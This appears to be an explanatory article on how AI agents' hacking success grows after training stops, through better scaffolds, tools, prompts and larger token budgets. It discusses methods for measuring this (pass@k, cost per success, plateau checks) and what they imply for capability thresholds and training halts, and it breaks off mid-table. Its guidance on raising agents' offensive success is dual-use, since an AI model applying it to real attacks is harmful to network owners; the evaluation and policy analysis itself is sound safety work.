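# Cyber capability gains after training stops, and what they mean for training halts triggered at a threshold

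## How a model can cross a cyber threshold after its training has stopped

Large AI models can find weaknesses in computer systems and write programs that exploit them. Defenders use this ability to repair software before anyone attacks it, but attackers can also use it to break in. The companies that build the strongest models test for it, and several have published rules that require action, such as extra safeguards or a stop to development, once a model reaches a stated level of hacking ability, called a *cyber threshold*. The most drastic action a rule can require is a *training halt*, which stops some or all training of new or stronger models, either at one company or by agreement among states. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, partly because of the hacking ability of a coming model, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical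 capabilities* (2026).

A training halt stops training, but a model's measured hacking ability also depends on things people keep changing afterward, such as the program that runs the model and the amount of computing they let it use. A finished model can therefore score higher a year after its release than it did on release day, so a model that was below the threshold when a halt began can stay in use and cross it later.

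### An invented example

Suppose a company develops a model called Heron (the model and all its numbers are invented). The company's threshold is taking over a simulated office network, from start to finish, in 50 percent of attempts. Heron succeeds in 20 percent and goes on sale. Some months later, a stronger successor reaches 55 percent while still in training. The company stops training it, and its competitors also agree to stop work on models that strong. Heron stays on sale because it scored below the threshold. A year later, an outside tester runs Heron on the same test, and it succeeds in 60 percent of attempts.

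Nobody has retrained Heron in the meantime. Its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to any input, are unchanged, which makes it a *fixed model*. But the tester ran it inside a newer program, gave it an analysis tool that did not exist when Heron was released, and let it read and write ten times as much text per attempt, because running the model had become cheaper. Heron now scores higher than its unfinished successor did on the day the halt stopped that model's training. With the same improvements, the successor would presumably have scored higher still.

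### What changes the weights and what does not

Developers set a model's weights in two phases. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. *Post-training* covers all later training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts at a task. Post-training can take much less time and money than pre-training, but it still changes the weights.

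A model alone takes in text and puts out text. To attack a network, it needs a *scaffold* (also called a harness), a program that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. Model and scaffold together make an *agent*, which can take many steps towards a goal. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent works as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the agent's memory, and this repeats for up to *N* rounds. If the task is still unsolved, the outer loop clears the memory and starts again, for up to *k* attempts.

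An attacker can raise *N* or *k* without changing the model's weights. Wei and colleagues list three further ways to improve the agent. The model can rewrite its own instructions after each failure or use practice tasks to redesign the scaffold's workflow, neither of which changes the weights. The attacker can also fine-tune the model on its own solutions to practice tasks, which does change them.

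| Change | Alters the weights? | In Heron's case |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Finished before release |
| Post-training | Yes | None since release |
| Scaffold | No | A newer program runs the model |
| Tools | No | A new analysis tool |
| Prompts | No | New instructions come with the new program |
| *Token budget* (the units of text a model may read and write in one attempt) | No | Ten times larger |

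A model's product name doesn't reliably show which rows apply. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored higher in government tests after the company supplied a newer checkpoint, meaning a later saved state of the weights, under the same name. If Heron's maker had done this without announcing it, the rise to 60 percent would have come from further training, and a strict enough halt could have prevented it. What outsiders can change also depends on who holds the weights. While Heron runs only on its maker's computers, outsiders can change the scaffold and the prompts but can fine-tune the model only if the company lets them. If Heron is an *open-weight model*, anyone can download, run and modify it, and nobody can recall it.

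Testers use the word *elicitation* for getting a model to show the most it can do, whether by prompting, scaffolding, a bigger computing budget or light training. Since light training counts, elicitation does not always leave the weights as they were. The rise in a model's measured ability when elicitation improves is the *elicitation gain*. In symbols, let *s*(*w*, *h*, *b*) be the success rate of weights *w* in scaffold *h* (tools and prompts included) with token budget *b*. Heron's elicitation gain is then

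*s*(*w*, *h*₁, *b*₁) − *s*(*w*, *h*₀, *b*₀) = 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points,

with the same *w* in both terms. A rule-maker who regards 50 percent as the danger level could have made the rule take effect at 10 percent instead. That distance of 40 points would be an *elicitation margin*, and with it Heron would have triggered the rule at release.

Heron and its scaffold both contribute to the 60 percent, and their shares may be hard to separate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has said that it cannot precisely separate the two contributions in its own cyber results. Wei and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by barring their imagined attacker from using outside knowledge or a stronger model, so that any improvement comes from the agent's own trial and error. The division hardly matters to the owner of a network under attack, but it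 matters a good deal for a halt, because a halt stops work on *w* and leaves everyone free to improve *h* and *b*.

### What the tests measure

A *capture-the-flag task* is a self-contained security puzzle. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, where only a successful attack can reach it, and the agent solves the task by submitting the string. A puzzle may require breaking a weak cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. These tasks are easy to run in large numbers and to grade. But even expert-level tasks test particular skills in isolation, while a real intrusion may involve a chain of dozens of steps across many machines.

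A *cyber range*, a simulated network in which the agent has to carry an attack through many steps, comes closer to that. The range in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Testers can report the average number of steps completed or the share of attempts that reach the end. Nobody defends this network, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms, so AISI treats success there as evidence about small, weakly defended systems. AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, the subject of its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models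 in the title solved it in every completed run.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, points to some limits of such tests. The tester tells the agent exactly what to aim for, and the model's training data may have included published solutions to a puzzle. Developers also use different scaffolds, which makes it hard to compare one company's scores with another's.

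A score measures how a model performs with a particular scaffold and budget on a particular set of tasks. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate assumes AISI's own testing set-up, 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks that resemble those in its collection. Headlines tend to leave out these conditions. AISI deliberately keeps the budget low so that it can compare models over several years, and acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what the models can do. This makes the set-up unsuitable for deciding whether a model is safely below a threshold.

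### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold as a worked instance

Most cyber thresholds set by the Forum's members are versions of two abilities: helping people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, and carrying out whole attacks with no human involved. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, sets cyber thresholds at two levels.

A model reaches **High** if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It may do so by running whole operations on its own against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with added defences beyond the ordinary), or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". At this level OpenAI requires security controls, and it requires safeguards against misuse before outside release.

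A model reaches **Critical** if it meets either of two conditions:

1. Without human intervention, a "tool-augmented model" can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and can do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.
2. When a person supplies no more than a high-level goal, the model is able to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets.

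The action at Critical is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Critical is therefore a halt threshold like the one in the Heron example, though better safeguards can lift the halt.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, the first and so far only one of its models to do so. It had rated the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. *Path to Astra* (2026) drops the word "tool-augmented" from the threshold's first condition. But OpenAI's claim still includes the scaffold, because its plain-language explanation is that Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

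On a narrow reading, the right tools are the ones the testers had at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the company's standard Codex harness, its "Ultra" setting for reasoning effort, web access, and up to 64 subagents, which take on parts of the work, as the tools for the expert-led tests. With these, Astra broke a widely used browser in 29 hours and needed 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release, which had protections that the first target lacked. Irregular, an outside security firm that tested Astra in its own isolated environments, also saw it break real software but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The targets and set-ups both differed, so the findings do not contradict each other. Still, someone who had only Irregular's result might well have doubted that Astra was Critical.

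On a wide reading, the right tools include ones that nobody has built yet, so no test could show that a model is below the threshold, and the rule could never clear one. OpenAI's framework takes a position between the two readings. It calls for testing with the best scaffolds available at the time, and also for fine-tuning if OpenAI intends to release the weights. It then treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what may emerge in use, and commits the company to watch for new techniques and reassess "as needed". This is a sensible account of the uncertainty, but it doesn't quantify it. A model that scores just under the threshold today gets the same verdict as one that scores far under it.

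A threshold based on training compute avoids this problem, because no later scaffold can change how much compute went into training a model. However, the Forum notes that although training compute is the easiest quantity to measure, more of it does not always mean more risk. Heron would always stay on the permitted side of a compute threshold, whatever it became able to do.

Anyone who sets a halt at a level of ability therefore has to answer two questions. The first is whether the halt still achieves anything if models already in use can cross the threshold afterwards. The halt did not keep Heron below 50 percent, but it did keep the successor unfinished, and the value of that depends on how much more capable the successor would have been. The second is whether the threshold must include a margin, and if so how large. With too small a margin, a finished model can still cross the threshold,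 as Heron did. A margin that is too large halts training because of models that would never have become dangerous, and defenders lose the use of whatever that training would have produced. Answering either question requires measuring how much a finished model can gain, and by which route.

### Why security work suits later improvement

There are reasons to expect larger gains in hacking than in many other kinds of work. The first reason Wei and colleagues give is that success is easy to check. A successful attack yields new access or secret data, so the agent can usually tell at once that it worked. This makes repeated attempts worthwhile. If an agent succeeds in 5 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, 20 of them give a 64 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the attacker needs no expert to identify the one that worked. The same signal can also separate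 successes from failures to produce fine-tuning data. Extra computing helps much less where feedback is missing or slow. AISI found this contrast between cyber tasks and medical questions, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

Attackers also have a financial incentive. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware alone transfers more than a billion dollars a year from victims to attackers, so an attacker may find even a very large computing bill worth paying. Defenders have money to spend too, since software companies pay rewards to outsiders who report flaws. Much of the improvement needs no criminal investment, because companies that sell coding agents have commercial reasons to build better scaffolds. A scaffold that helps a model repair software is likely to help it attack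 software as well.

The argument from easy checking is weaker for some targets than for others. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that an attacker can reset from those that retain the effects of earlier attempts. Someone studying a copy of a program on their own machine can fail a thousand times and lose only computing time. If a login page locks the account after a few wrong guesses, the attacker has to improve beforehand on practice material and then succeed on roughly the first try. A tester who resets a cyber range after every run is giving the agent a resettable environment. One success in ten runs would be alarming if the target were a program that an attacker can copy, but rather less so if it were a live network whose owners notice the first failure.

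## Testing a fixed model with more computing time

The simplest way to get more out of a fixed model is to let it work for longer. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks models over time. Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, each of which would take human experts more than eight hours. With the cap removed, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. In the notation *s*(*w*, *h*, *b*), the weights *w* stayed the same and the budget *b* grew.

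Someone setting a threshold needs to know how the score will change as computing gets even cheaper. That requires plotting success rates over a wide range of budgets, not just two.

### Running the test

The tester keeps the weights and the scaffold constant and picks budgets that span several powers of ten, say from 100,000 tokens to 100 million. There is usually no need to run each budget separately. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let every run go on until it succeeds or stops, and record how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. The same runs then give the success rate at every smaller budget:

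*S*(*t*) = (runs that had succeeded by *t* tokens) ÷ (all runs)

The tester plots *S*(*t*) against the logarithm of *t*, so that each tenfold increase in tokens takes up the same width on the page.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent that works through millions of tokens fills that window many times over. The scaffold for a long run therefore needs *context compaction*, which replaces the older part of the agent's history with a summary that the model writes. McFadyen and colleagues trigger it at 130,000 tokens, about 65 percent of the smallest window among their models. Without compaction, a run may break off or lose its early findings when the window fills, and the curve flattens for a reason that has little to do with hacking skill. The token counts include everything the model reads, and an agent rereads its history at each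 step, so a budget of 50 million tokens covers much less than 50 million tokens of new work.

Single runs depend heavily on luck. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance of failing five runs in a row and a 35 percent chance of failing ten. Zero successes in a few runs is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task, and McFadyen and colleagues use five runs per task. Uneven numbers of runs also make results harder to interpret. On The Last Ones, its 32-step range, AISI gave some models 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five from there to 100 million, so a bend in those models' curves at 10 million could come from the change in sample.

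The tester also has to decide what feedback the agent gets during a test. In the cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues analyze, the agent learned whether it had succeeded but got no hints about partial progress. This is fairly realistic for hacking, where success is easy to check.

### Telling a plateau from a cap

If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the test has measured only part of what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues check for this by comparing the success rate *y* at the cap with the rate at half the cap:

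*g* = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] ÷ log₁₀ 2

*g* is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a rise from 31 to 34 percent over the last doubling of tokens gives a *g* of about 10. A value below 1 counts as a plateau.

A very small gain can keep *g* above 1. The capture-the-flag set has 71 tasks with five runs each, for a total of 355 runs, so one success in the second half of the budget adds 0.28 percentage points to the success rate and makes *g* about 0.9. Two such successes make it about 1.9, which counts as continued growth. On The Last Ones, which has five runs, one extra step in a single run is enough. A *g* slightly above 1 therefore means only that the model has not completely stopped improving, and the size of *g* is more informative than whether it exceeds 1.

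A flat curve needs checking too, because the test itself can flatten it. Many evaluations limit the number of turns or the running time, and an agent that hits one of those limits can't use its remaining tokens. Checking how the failed runs ended can reveal whether the test was the cause. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, 39 percent of failed runs ended because the tokens ran out, even though the agent had been told after each submission whether it was right. Some of those runs might have succeeded with more tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, nearly all the failed runs ended because the model kept submitting much the same answer. That looks more like a real limit, although the test contributed by stopping a run once a second model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent.

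The tester can raise whichever limit the failed runs hit and rerun the unsolved tasks. If the curve stays flat, the model has plateaued in this scaffold, though a better scaffold may still improve its results.

Curves also flatten when a model nears the maximum score on a test. A success rate of 98 percent can hardly rise, even if a larger budget makes the model much stronger, so measuring further gains requires harder tasks. A model that scores zero, meanwhile, may be close to succeeding. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, but it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which summarizes AISI's findings. Someone deciding whether Sol could stay in use during a halt would want to know which of these changes, if any, would be enough.

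### What larger budgets have added in cyber tests

Until late 2025, testers had some reason to keep token budgets small, because many models stopped improving early in a run. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that these models lost track of their plans over thousands of interactions, forgot what they had learned about the target, and failed to recover from dead ends. If a model had failed in these ways by 5 million tokens, another 45 million would help it little.

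AISI and Irregular then tested whether this was still true, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports the results. Each organization ran some of its private tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used compaction or something close to it. Older and newer models all improved with larger budgets, but the newer ones could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the field's usual settings. The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as ones the models couldn't solve.

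AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, with each doubling adding about the same number of percentage points. Each further gain therefore costs twice as much as the last, which somewhat limits what an attacker can buy. But the starting price was low. Runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost under $1 on the easier tasks, up to $20 on most of the others and close to $100 on a few of the hardest. Testing becomes expensive mainly because it takes many runs. At $10 each, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550.

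AISI states three limits. The study covered only cyber tasks. It could not separate the scaffold's share of the gain from the model's, although the difference between older and newer models in the same type of scaffold suggests that the model matters. The samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to estimate the success rates precisely, so the curves and any plateaus in them could shift with more runs. The third limit is the most awkward for rule-makers, because a threshold depends on the success rate.

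Isolated puzzles might exaggerate the benefit, since a model can keep hammering at one weakness. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, looked at longer attacks. They tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on The Last Ones and on a 7-step attack against an industrial control system. Progress again rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of tokens. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens added up to 59 percent, the curves showed no plateau, and the operator needed no particular technical skill to get the gain. (Newer models also did better than older ones at equal budgets.)

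The 59 percent appears to be a relative increase in steps completed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps at 10 million tokens, and 59 percent more is 15.6, close to the 16 steps that AISI later reported for the same model. That is a rise from about 31 to 49 percent of the total.

Steps are an uneven measure of progress because some take much longer than others. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 percent, but Folkerts and colleagues estimated that those steps would take a human expert roughly 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. Because the remaining steps were slower, extending the straight line would not be a safe way to predict the budget at which a model finishes the attack. More computing time also did not work well on every kind of target. On the industrial range, even the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps.

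McFadyen and colleagues applied the same analysis to AISI's cyber results and to results from five other benchmarks. The cyber data covered ten models on the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, capped at 50 million tokens, and five models on The Last Ones, capped at 100 million. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the cap. On The Last Ones, three were still improving and two had stopped, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seems to have got stuck early, while the newest, a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps. These data come from AISI's earlier work, so their agreement with the first two studies is not independent confirmation. Only Irregular's half of the joint study used tasks from an organization other than AISI.

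Newer models gained more from large token budgets. Across the ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks, the rank correlation between release date and success at the cap was 0.94, where 1 is an exact match. Release date correlated equally strongly with the number of points a model gained per tenfold increase in tokens, counted from where it began to solve tasks. On the 27 tasks that every model could solve, newer models also needed fewer output tokens, with the newest using about 40 percent as many as the oldest on the fitted trend. This year's models are thus likely to gain more than last year's did, so a margin based on old measurements will tend to be too low.

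### Where larger budgets added little

Outside cybersecurity, the results are mixed. For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues compared results at the largest commonly used budget with results at their own, larger budget. The gap between the two budgets varies a good deal across benchmarks, so the last column of the table divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget.

| Benchmark | Budgets compared (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
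|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

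TerminalBench gained little in total because the comparison covers a narrow range of budgets, which also makes its rate per tenfold increase a rough extrapolation. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely changed even with 600 times the budget. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that gains depend on whether a task lets the model search, test and revise. Software engineering offers many chances to do so, which makes the weak result on SWE-Bench Pro harder to explain than the one on HealthBench. A different scaffold might change the SWE-Bench Pro result. These figures are averages, and models differed widely, with a standard deviation of about 11 points on FrontierMath.

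It is therefore risky to apply a figure from one field to another. A company that finds no benefit from larger computing budgets in its medical or coding tests still doesn't know whether they would improve its model's hacking.

### More attempts instead of longer ones

An attacker can also spend computing time on repeated attempts. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Testers don't know *p*, only that *c* of their *n* runs succeeded, and the standard estimate is

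pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. The fraction is the share of such picks that contain no success.

The first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. Ten runs make 45 different pairs, and 21 of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53 percent. For five attempts, the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 92 percent. Because the same test result gives a success rate of 30 percent with one attempt and 92 percent with five, a threshold has to specify the number of attempts.

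The calculation holds for one task at a time. Suppose a model always solves half of the tasks in a set and never solves the rest. Its average success rate and its average pass@10 are both 50 percent. A model with an even chance on every task would have the same average success rate, but its pass@10 would be 99.9 percent. Published average success rates don't distinguish these cases, so the tester has to compute pass@k for each task and then average the results.

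Five attempts at 100 million tokens each use 500 million tokens, which could instead go to one longer run. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full budget with ten runs at a tenth of it, but only on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Splitting the budget helped a lot on the two question-and-answer sets, raising success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 percent. It helped much less on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, where the agent works step by step with tools, and only at budgets of several million tokens or more. The newest models gained least from splitting, and three of them did worse with it on FrontierMath. Hacking tasks resemble the step-by-step group, so a tester should first make each run long enough and then add repeats, because even a hundred short runs could miss every task that needs a long one.

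### Resettable and live targets

Pass@k suits the targets that Wei and colleagues call resettable, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time. On a live network, a failed attempt may lock the attacker out or alert the network's owners.

A small model shows how much difference this makes. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failed attempt puts an end to the whole effort. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts they are prepared to make, is

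*p* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*]

With *p* at 5 percent, pass@20 on a resettable target is 64 percent, and further attempts push the figure towards 100. On a live target where each failure has a 50 percent chance of ending the effort (*d* = 50 percent), the attacker's chance of ever getting in is at most 9.5 percent, however many attempts are planned. If a larger budget per attempt raises *p* to 30 percent, that limit rises to 46 percent. The success rate of one long run therefore matters more than pass@k for live targets.

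However, an attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can make one attempt on each of 20 networks, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is again 64 percent. Ransomware groups often work this way. Traces of earlier attempts on a target can also sometimes help an attacker. In the tests behind RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model used progress that another model had left on the target, which saved it time and money. If a network's owners only partly clean up after an intrusion, the next attacker could get the same head start.

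None of the ranges discussed here can be used to estimate *d*. Even Zero Energy, which has automated security controls, had no security team monitoring it and responding, as Thesis9 notes. RAND argues that tests should include active defenders. Until they do, a success rate from a range is best treated as *p* for a network that nobody is monitoring.

### Cost per success

Irregular proposes measuring *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. This measure accounts for both how long attempts run and how many are made, and it estimates what an attacker should expect to pay for one working attack.

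AISI and Irregular plotted the cost per success against the token budget for some of their harder tasks and found that it falls at first and then rises. At very small budgets, almost every run fails, so each success is expensive. As the budget grows, more runs succeed and the cost falls. At still larger budgets, the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake or run into a problem the model can't solve, so the cost rises again. AISI suggests that testers find the lowest point of this curve and use it to choose a cost-effective budget.

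An invented case shows both how this works and where it can mislead. Suppose that Heron never succeeds within 1 million tokens, that its success rate rises by 20 points for each tenfold increase after that, and that a million tokens cost $1. Charging each run for its full budget gives:

| Tokens per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 3.5% | $43 |
| 3 million | 9.5% | $31 |
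| 10 million | 20% | $50 |
| 30 million | 29.5% | $102 |
| 100 million | 40% | $250 |

Heron uses the fewest tokens per success at a budget of about 3 million tokens, where it succeeds in 9.5 percent of runs. Whenever success rises with the logarithm of the budget and every run uses its full budget, tokens per success are lowest at about 2.7 times the budget at which successes begin, but the success rate keeps rising well beyond that point. A tester who stopped there would therefore underestimate Heron, which can reach 40 percent with a larger budget.

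The lowest point on the curve is a good guide to how an attacker would work against a resettable target, making about ten cheap attempts for about $31 in total. But an attacker with only one attempt at a live network would pay $100 for a 40 percent chance of success. Some tasks, like those in AISI's set that took more than 10 million tokens, can't be solved in a short run, so the cheap end of the curve is useless for them. A test meant to inform a threshold should find the lowest point and then continue well beyond it, until the curve flattens or the budget exceeds what a serious attacker could pay.

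How much computing time an attacker can afford depends on the price of tokens, which varies widely between models. A run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. On tasks that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved reliably, the cost per task was about $12.50 with Opus and 28 cents with DeepSeek.

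Newer models can also lower the cost by needing less time. On Zero Energy, the median cost per solve fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The $50 figure in news reports was the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 papers, company announcements, leaderboards and other sources that report results on the benchmarks they studied, and 42 of them gave no token limit. A score from one of those 42 can't show that a model is safely below a threshold, because outsiders can't tell whether the model had stopped improving or had run out of tokens.

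## Testing a fixed model with better scaffolds, tools and prompts

A larger budget doesn't help an agent that is stuck. In one of Wei and colleagues' runs, which had a limit of 60 rounds, the agent began repeating the same reply in round 5 and continued until the last round. A better scaffold might have interrupted the repetition or given the model a tool to get past the obstacle. That would improve *h* in *s*(*w*, *h*, *b*) while *w* and *b* stayed the same.

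Scaffolds are harder to test than token budgets. A tester can raise the budget and see whether performance keeps improving, but can only test scaffolds that somebody has already thought of. Trying several scaffolds shows how much the choice matters and sets a minimum for what the model can do, but it doesn't rule out someone building a better one later.

### What each part of a scaffold fixes

Most parts of a scaffold exist to address a particular way that agents kept failing. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, examined logs of agents that had tried, and mostly failed, to break into simulated company networks. The best of these agents was a model with an ordinary command line and a prompt that a security expert had helped write. Depending on the model and the network, 47 to 90 percent of its commands were unrelated to any step the attack required. *Planning* addresses this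 failure by making the model write down what it intends to do before it acts, and sometimes plan again partway through.

*Memory* is the part that controls what the model sees of its own history. One of the agents in those logs ran 108 commands and built up 54,000 tokens of history, including one result with more than 30,000 characters of file names. A scaffold can shorten such results, summarize older ones, or keep the facts in a database that the model queries when it needs them. But cutting too much also causes failures. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) started from a scaffold that cut every result to 500 characters and showed the model only its last five actions. Its improved version kept the whole history and allowed 3,500 characters per result.

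An agent may pick the right step but carry it out badly. Singer and colleagues found that their best agent used incorrect commands for 6 to 41 percent of the relevant steps. *Tools* take over some of the work that models do unreliably. Naptime, a system built by Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google's security research team Project Zero, gives models a code browser, a Python interpreter for exact calculations, and a debugger that shows what a program is doing while it runs.

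A model may make little use of a tool it is given. In *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, the security company depthfirst describes giving its agent a way to inspect a running program, but the agent mostly went on guessing. It used inspection much more once a second agent ran the inspections and reported the findings. Using several agents also keeps the main agent's memory clear, because a subagent can read through long output and return only the result.

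*Self-checking* catches wrong answers and errors that the agent would otherwise build on. In Naptime, a separate program runs every proposed solution to see whether it works. If no such test exists, a second call to the model can review the work. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tried this kind of review on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. In attempts at the harder tasks that ran into a tool error, agents in a scaffold with a planner, an actor and a reviewer reached the right answer 57 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for a scaffold that planned first but had no reviewer and 38 percent for a simple loop. The reviewer therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement over the simple loop.

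Prompts can matter as much as any of these parts. depthfirst's first prompt didn't explain how the test would run the agent's solutions, and when a plausible solution failed, the agent tended to conclude that the test was broken and stop looking. The company added an explanation and made related changes, and success on its practice tasks rose from 30 percent to almost 38 percent.

### Running a fair comparison

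To measure what a scaffold contributes, the tester changes only the scaffold and keeps the weights, tasks, token budget and number of attempts per task constant. The budget has to include the tokens that planners, reviewers and subagents use. Otherwise a scaffold with six agents gets about six times the compute of a simple loop, and the tester can't separate the scaffold's effect from the effect of the larger budget.

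People improve scaffolds by studying failures, so a scaffold usually does better on the tasks they studied than on new ones. Wei and colleagues therefore divided one of their task sets into 54 practice tasks and 36 test tasks. If a tester tries ten scaffolds and reports the best score, that score is also probably a little too high, because of luck. The tester can avoid this by picking the best scaffold on the practice tasks and then reporting its score on the test tasks.

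Software faults can badly distort the result. In Starace's experiment, an error in the connection to Anthropic's models ended many runs early, mainly in the two more elaborate scaffolds. A tester who hadn't read the error messages would have counted those runs as failures and reported a gap of 14 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. Excluding those runs, the gap is 28 points.

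Comparing scaffolds task by task also shows whether they solve different tasks. Suppose Heron solves 40 of 100 tasks in each of two scaffolds. An attacker who has both can solve 80 tasks if the two sets don't overlap, but only 40 if they are the same. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) tested for this by running a single model, alias2-mini, in several differently built scaffolds with the same budget per puzzle. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that on 33 puzzles, no scaffold was best throughout, and a system in which the scaffolds shared their findings beat each of them alone. Running several scaffolds on a puzzle also means making several attempts at it, so anyone repeating the experiment should check that the combined system gets no more tokens in total than the best single scaffold.

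The same survey found no other paper in its collection that evaluated scaffolds themselves. But some newer tests show a scaffold's effect directly by running the same model in different setups. *ExploitBench* (2026), which measures how far agents get towards a working exploit, reports results for a model in a plain common program, with coaching during the run, and in its maker's own command-line agent.

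### Five ways to improve one small model

Wei and colleagues used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct in a scaffold that New York University researchers had built for capture-the-flag tasks. They imagined an attacker who spends less than $36 to use an H100, a graphics chip used for AI, for 8 hours and can improve the agent in any of five ways. The 36 test tasks come from InterCode CTF, a set of puzzles written for high-school students. Before any improvements, the agent solved 58 percent of them in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds.

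The best result within the budget was more than 40 percent above this baseline. The figure is relative, so it means an increase from 58 percent to at least 81, or 23 percentage points. Counts of unsolved tasks in the paper's appendix show roughly what each method contributed. (The starting values in the table differ slightly, apparently because the averages cover different sets of runs.)

| Method | Attempts per task | Unsolved tasks out of 36 | What 8 hours allow |
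|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the attempt | 10 | 15.1 → 7.0 | Up to 33 attempts |
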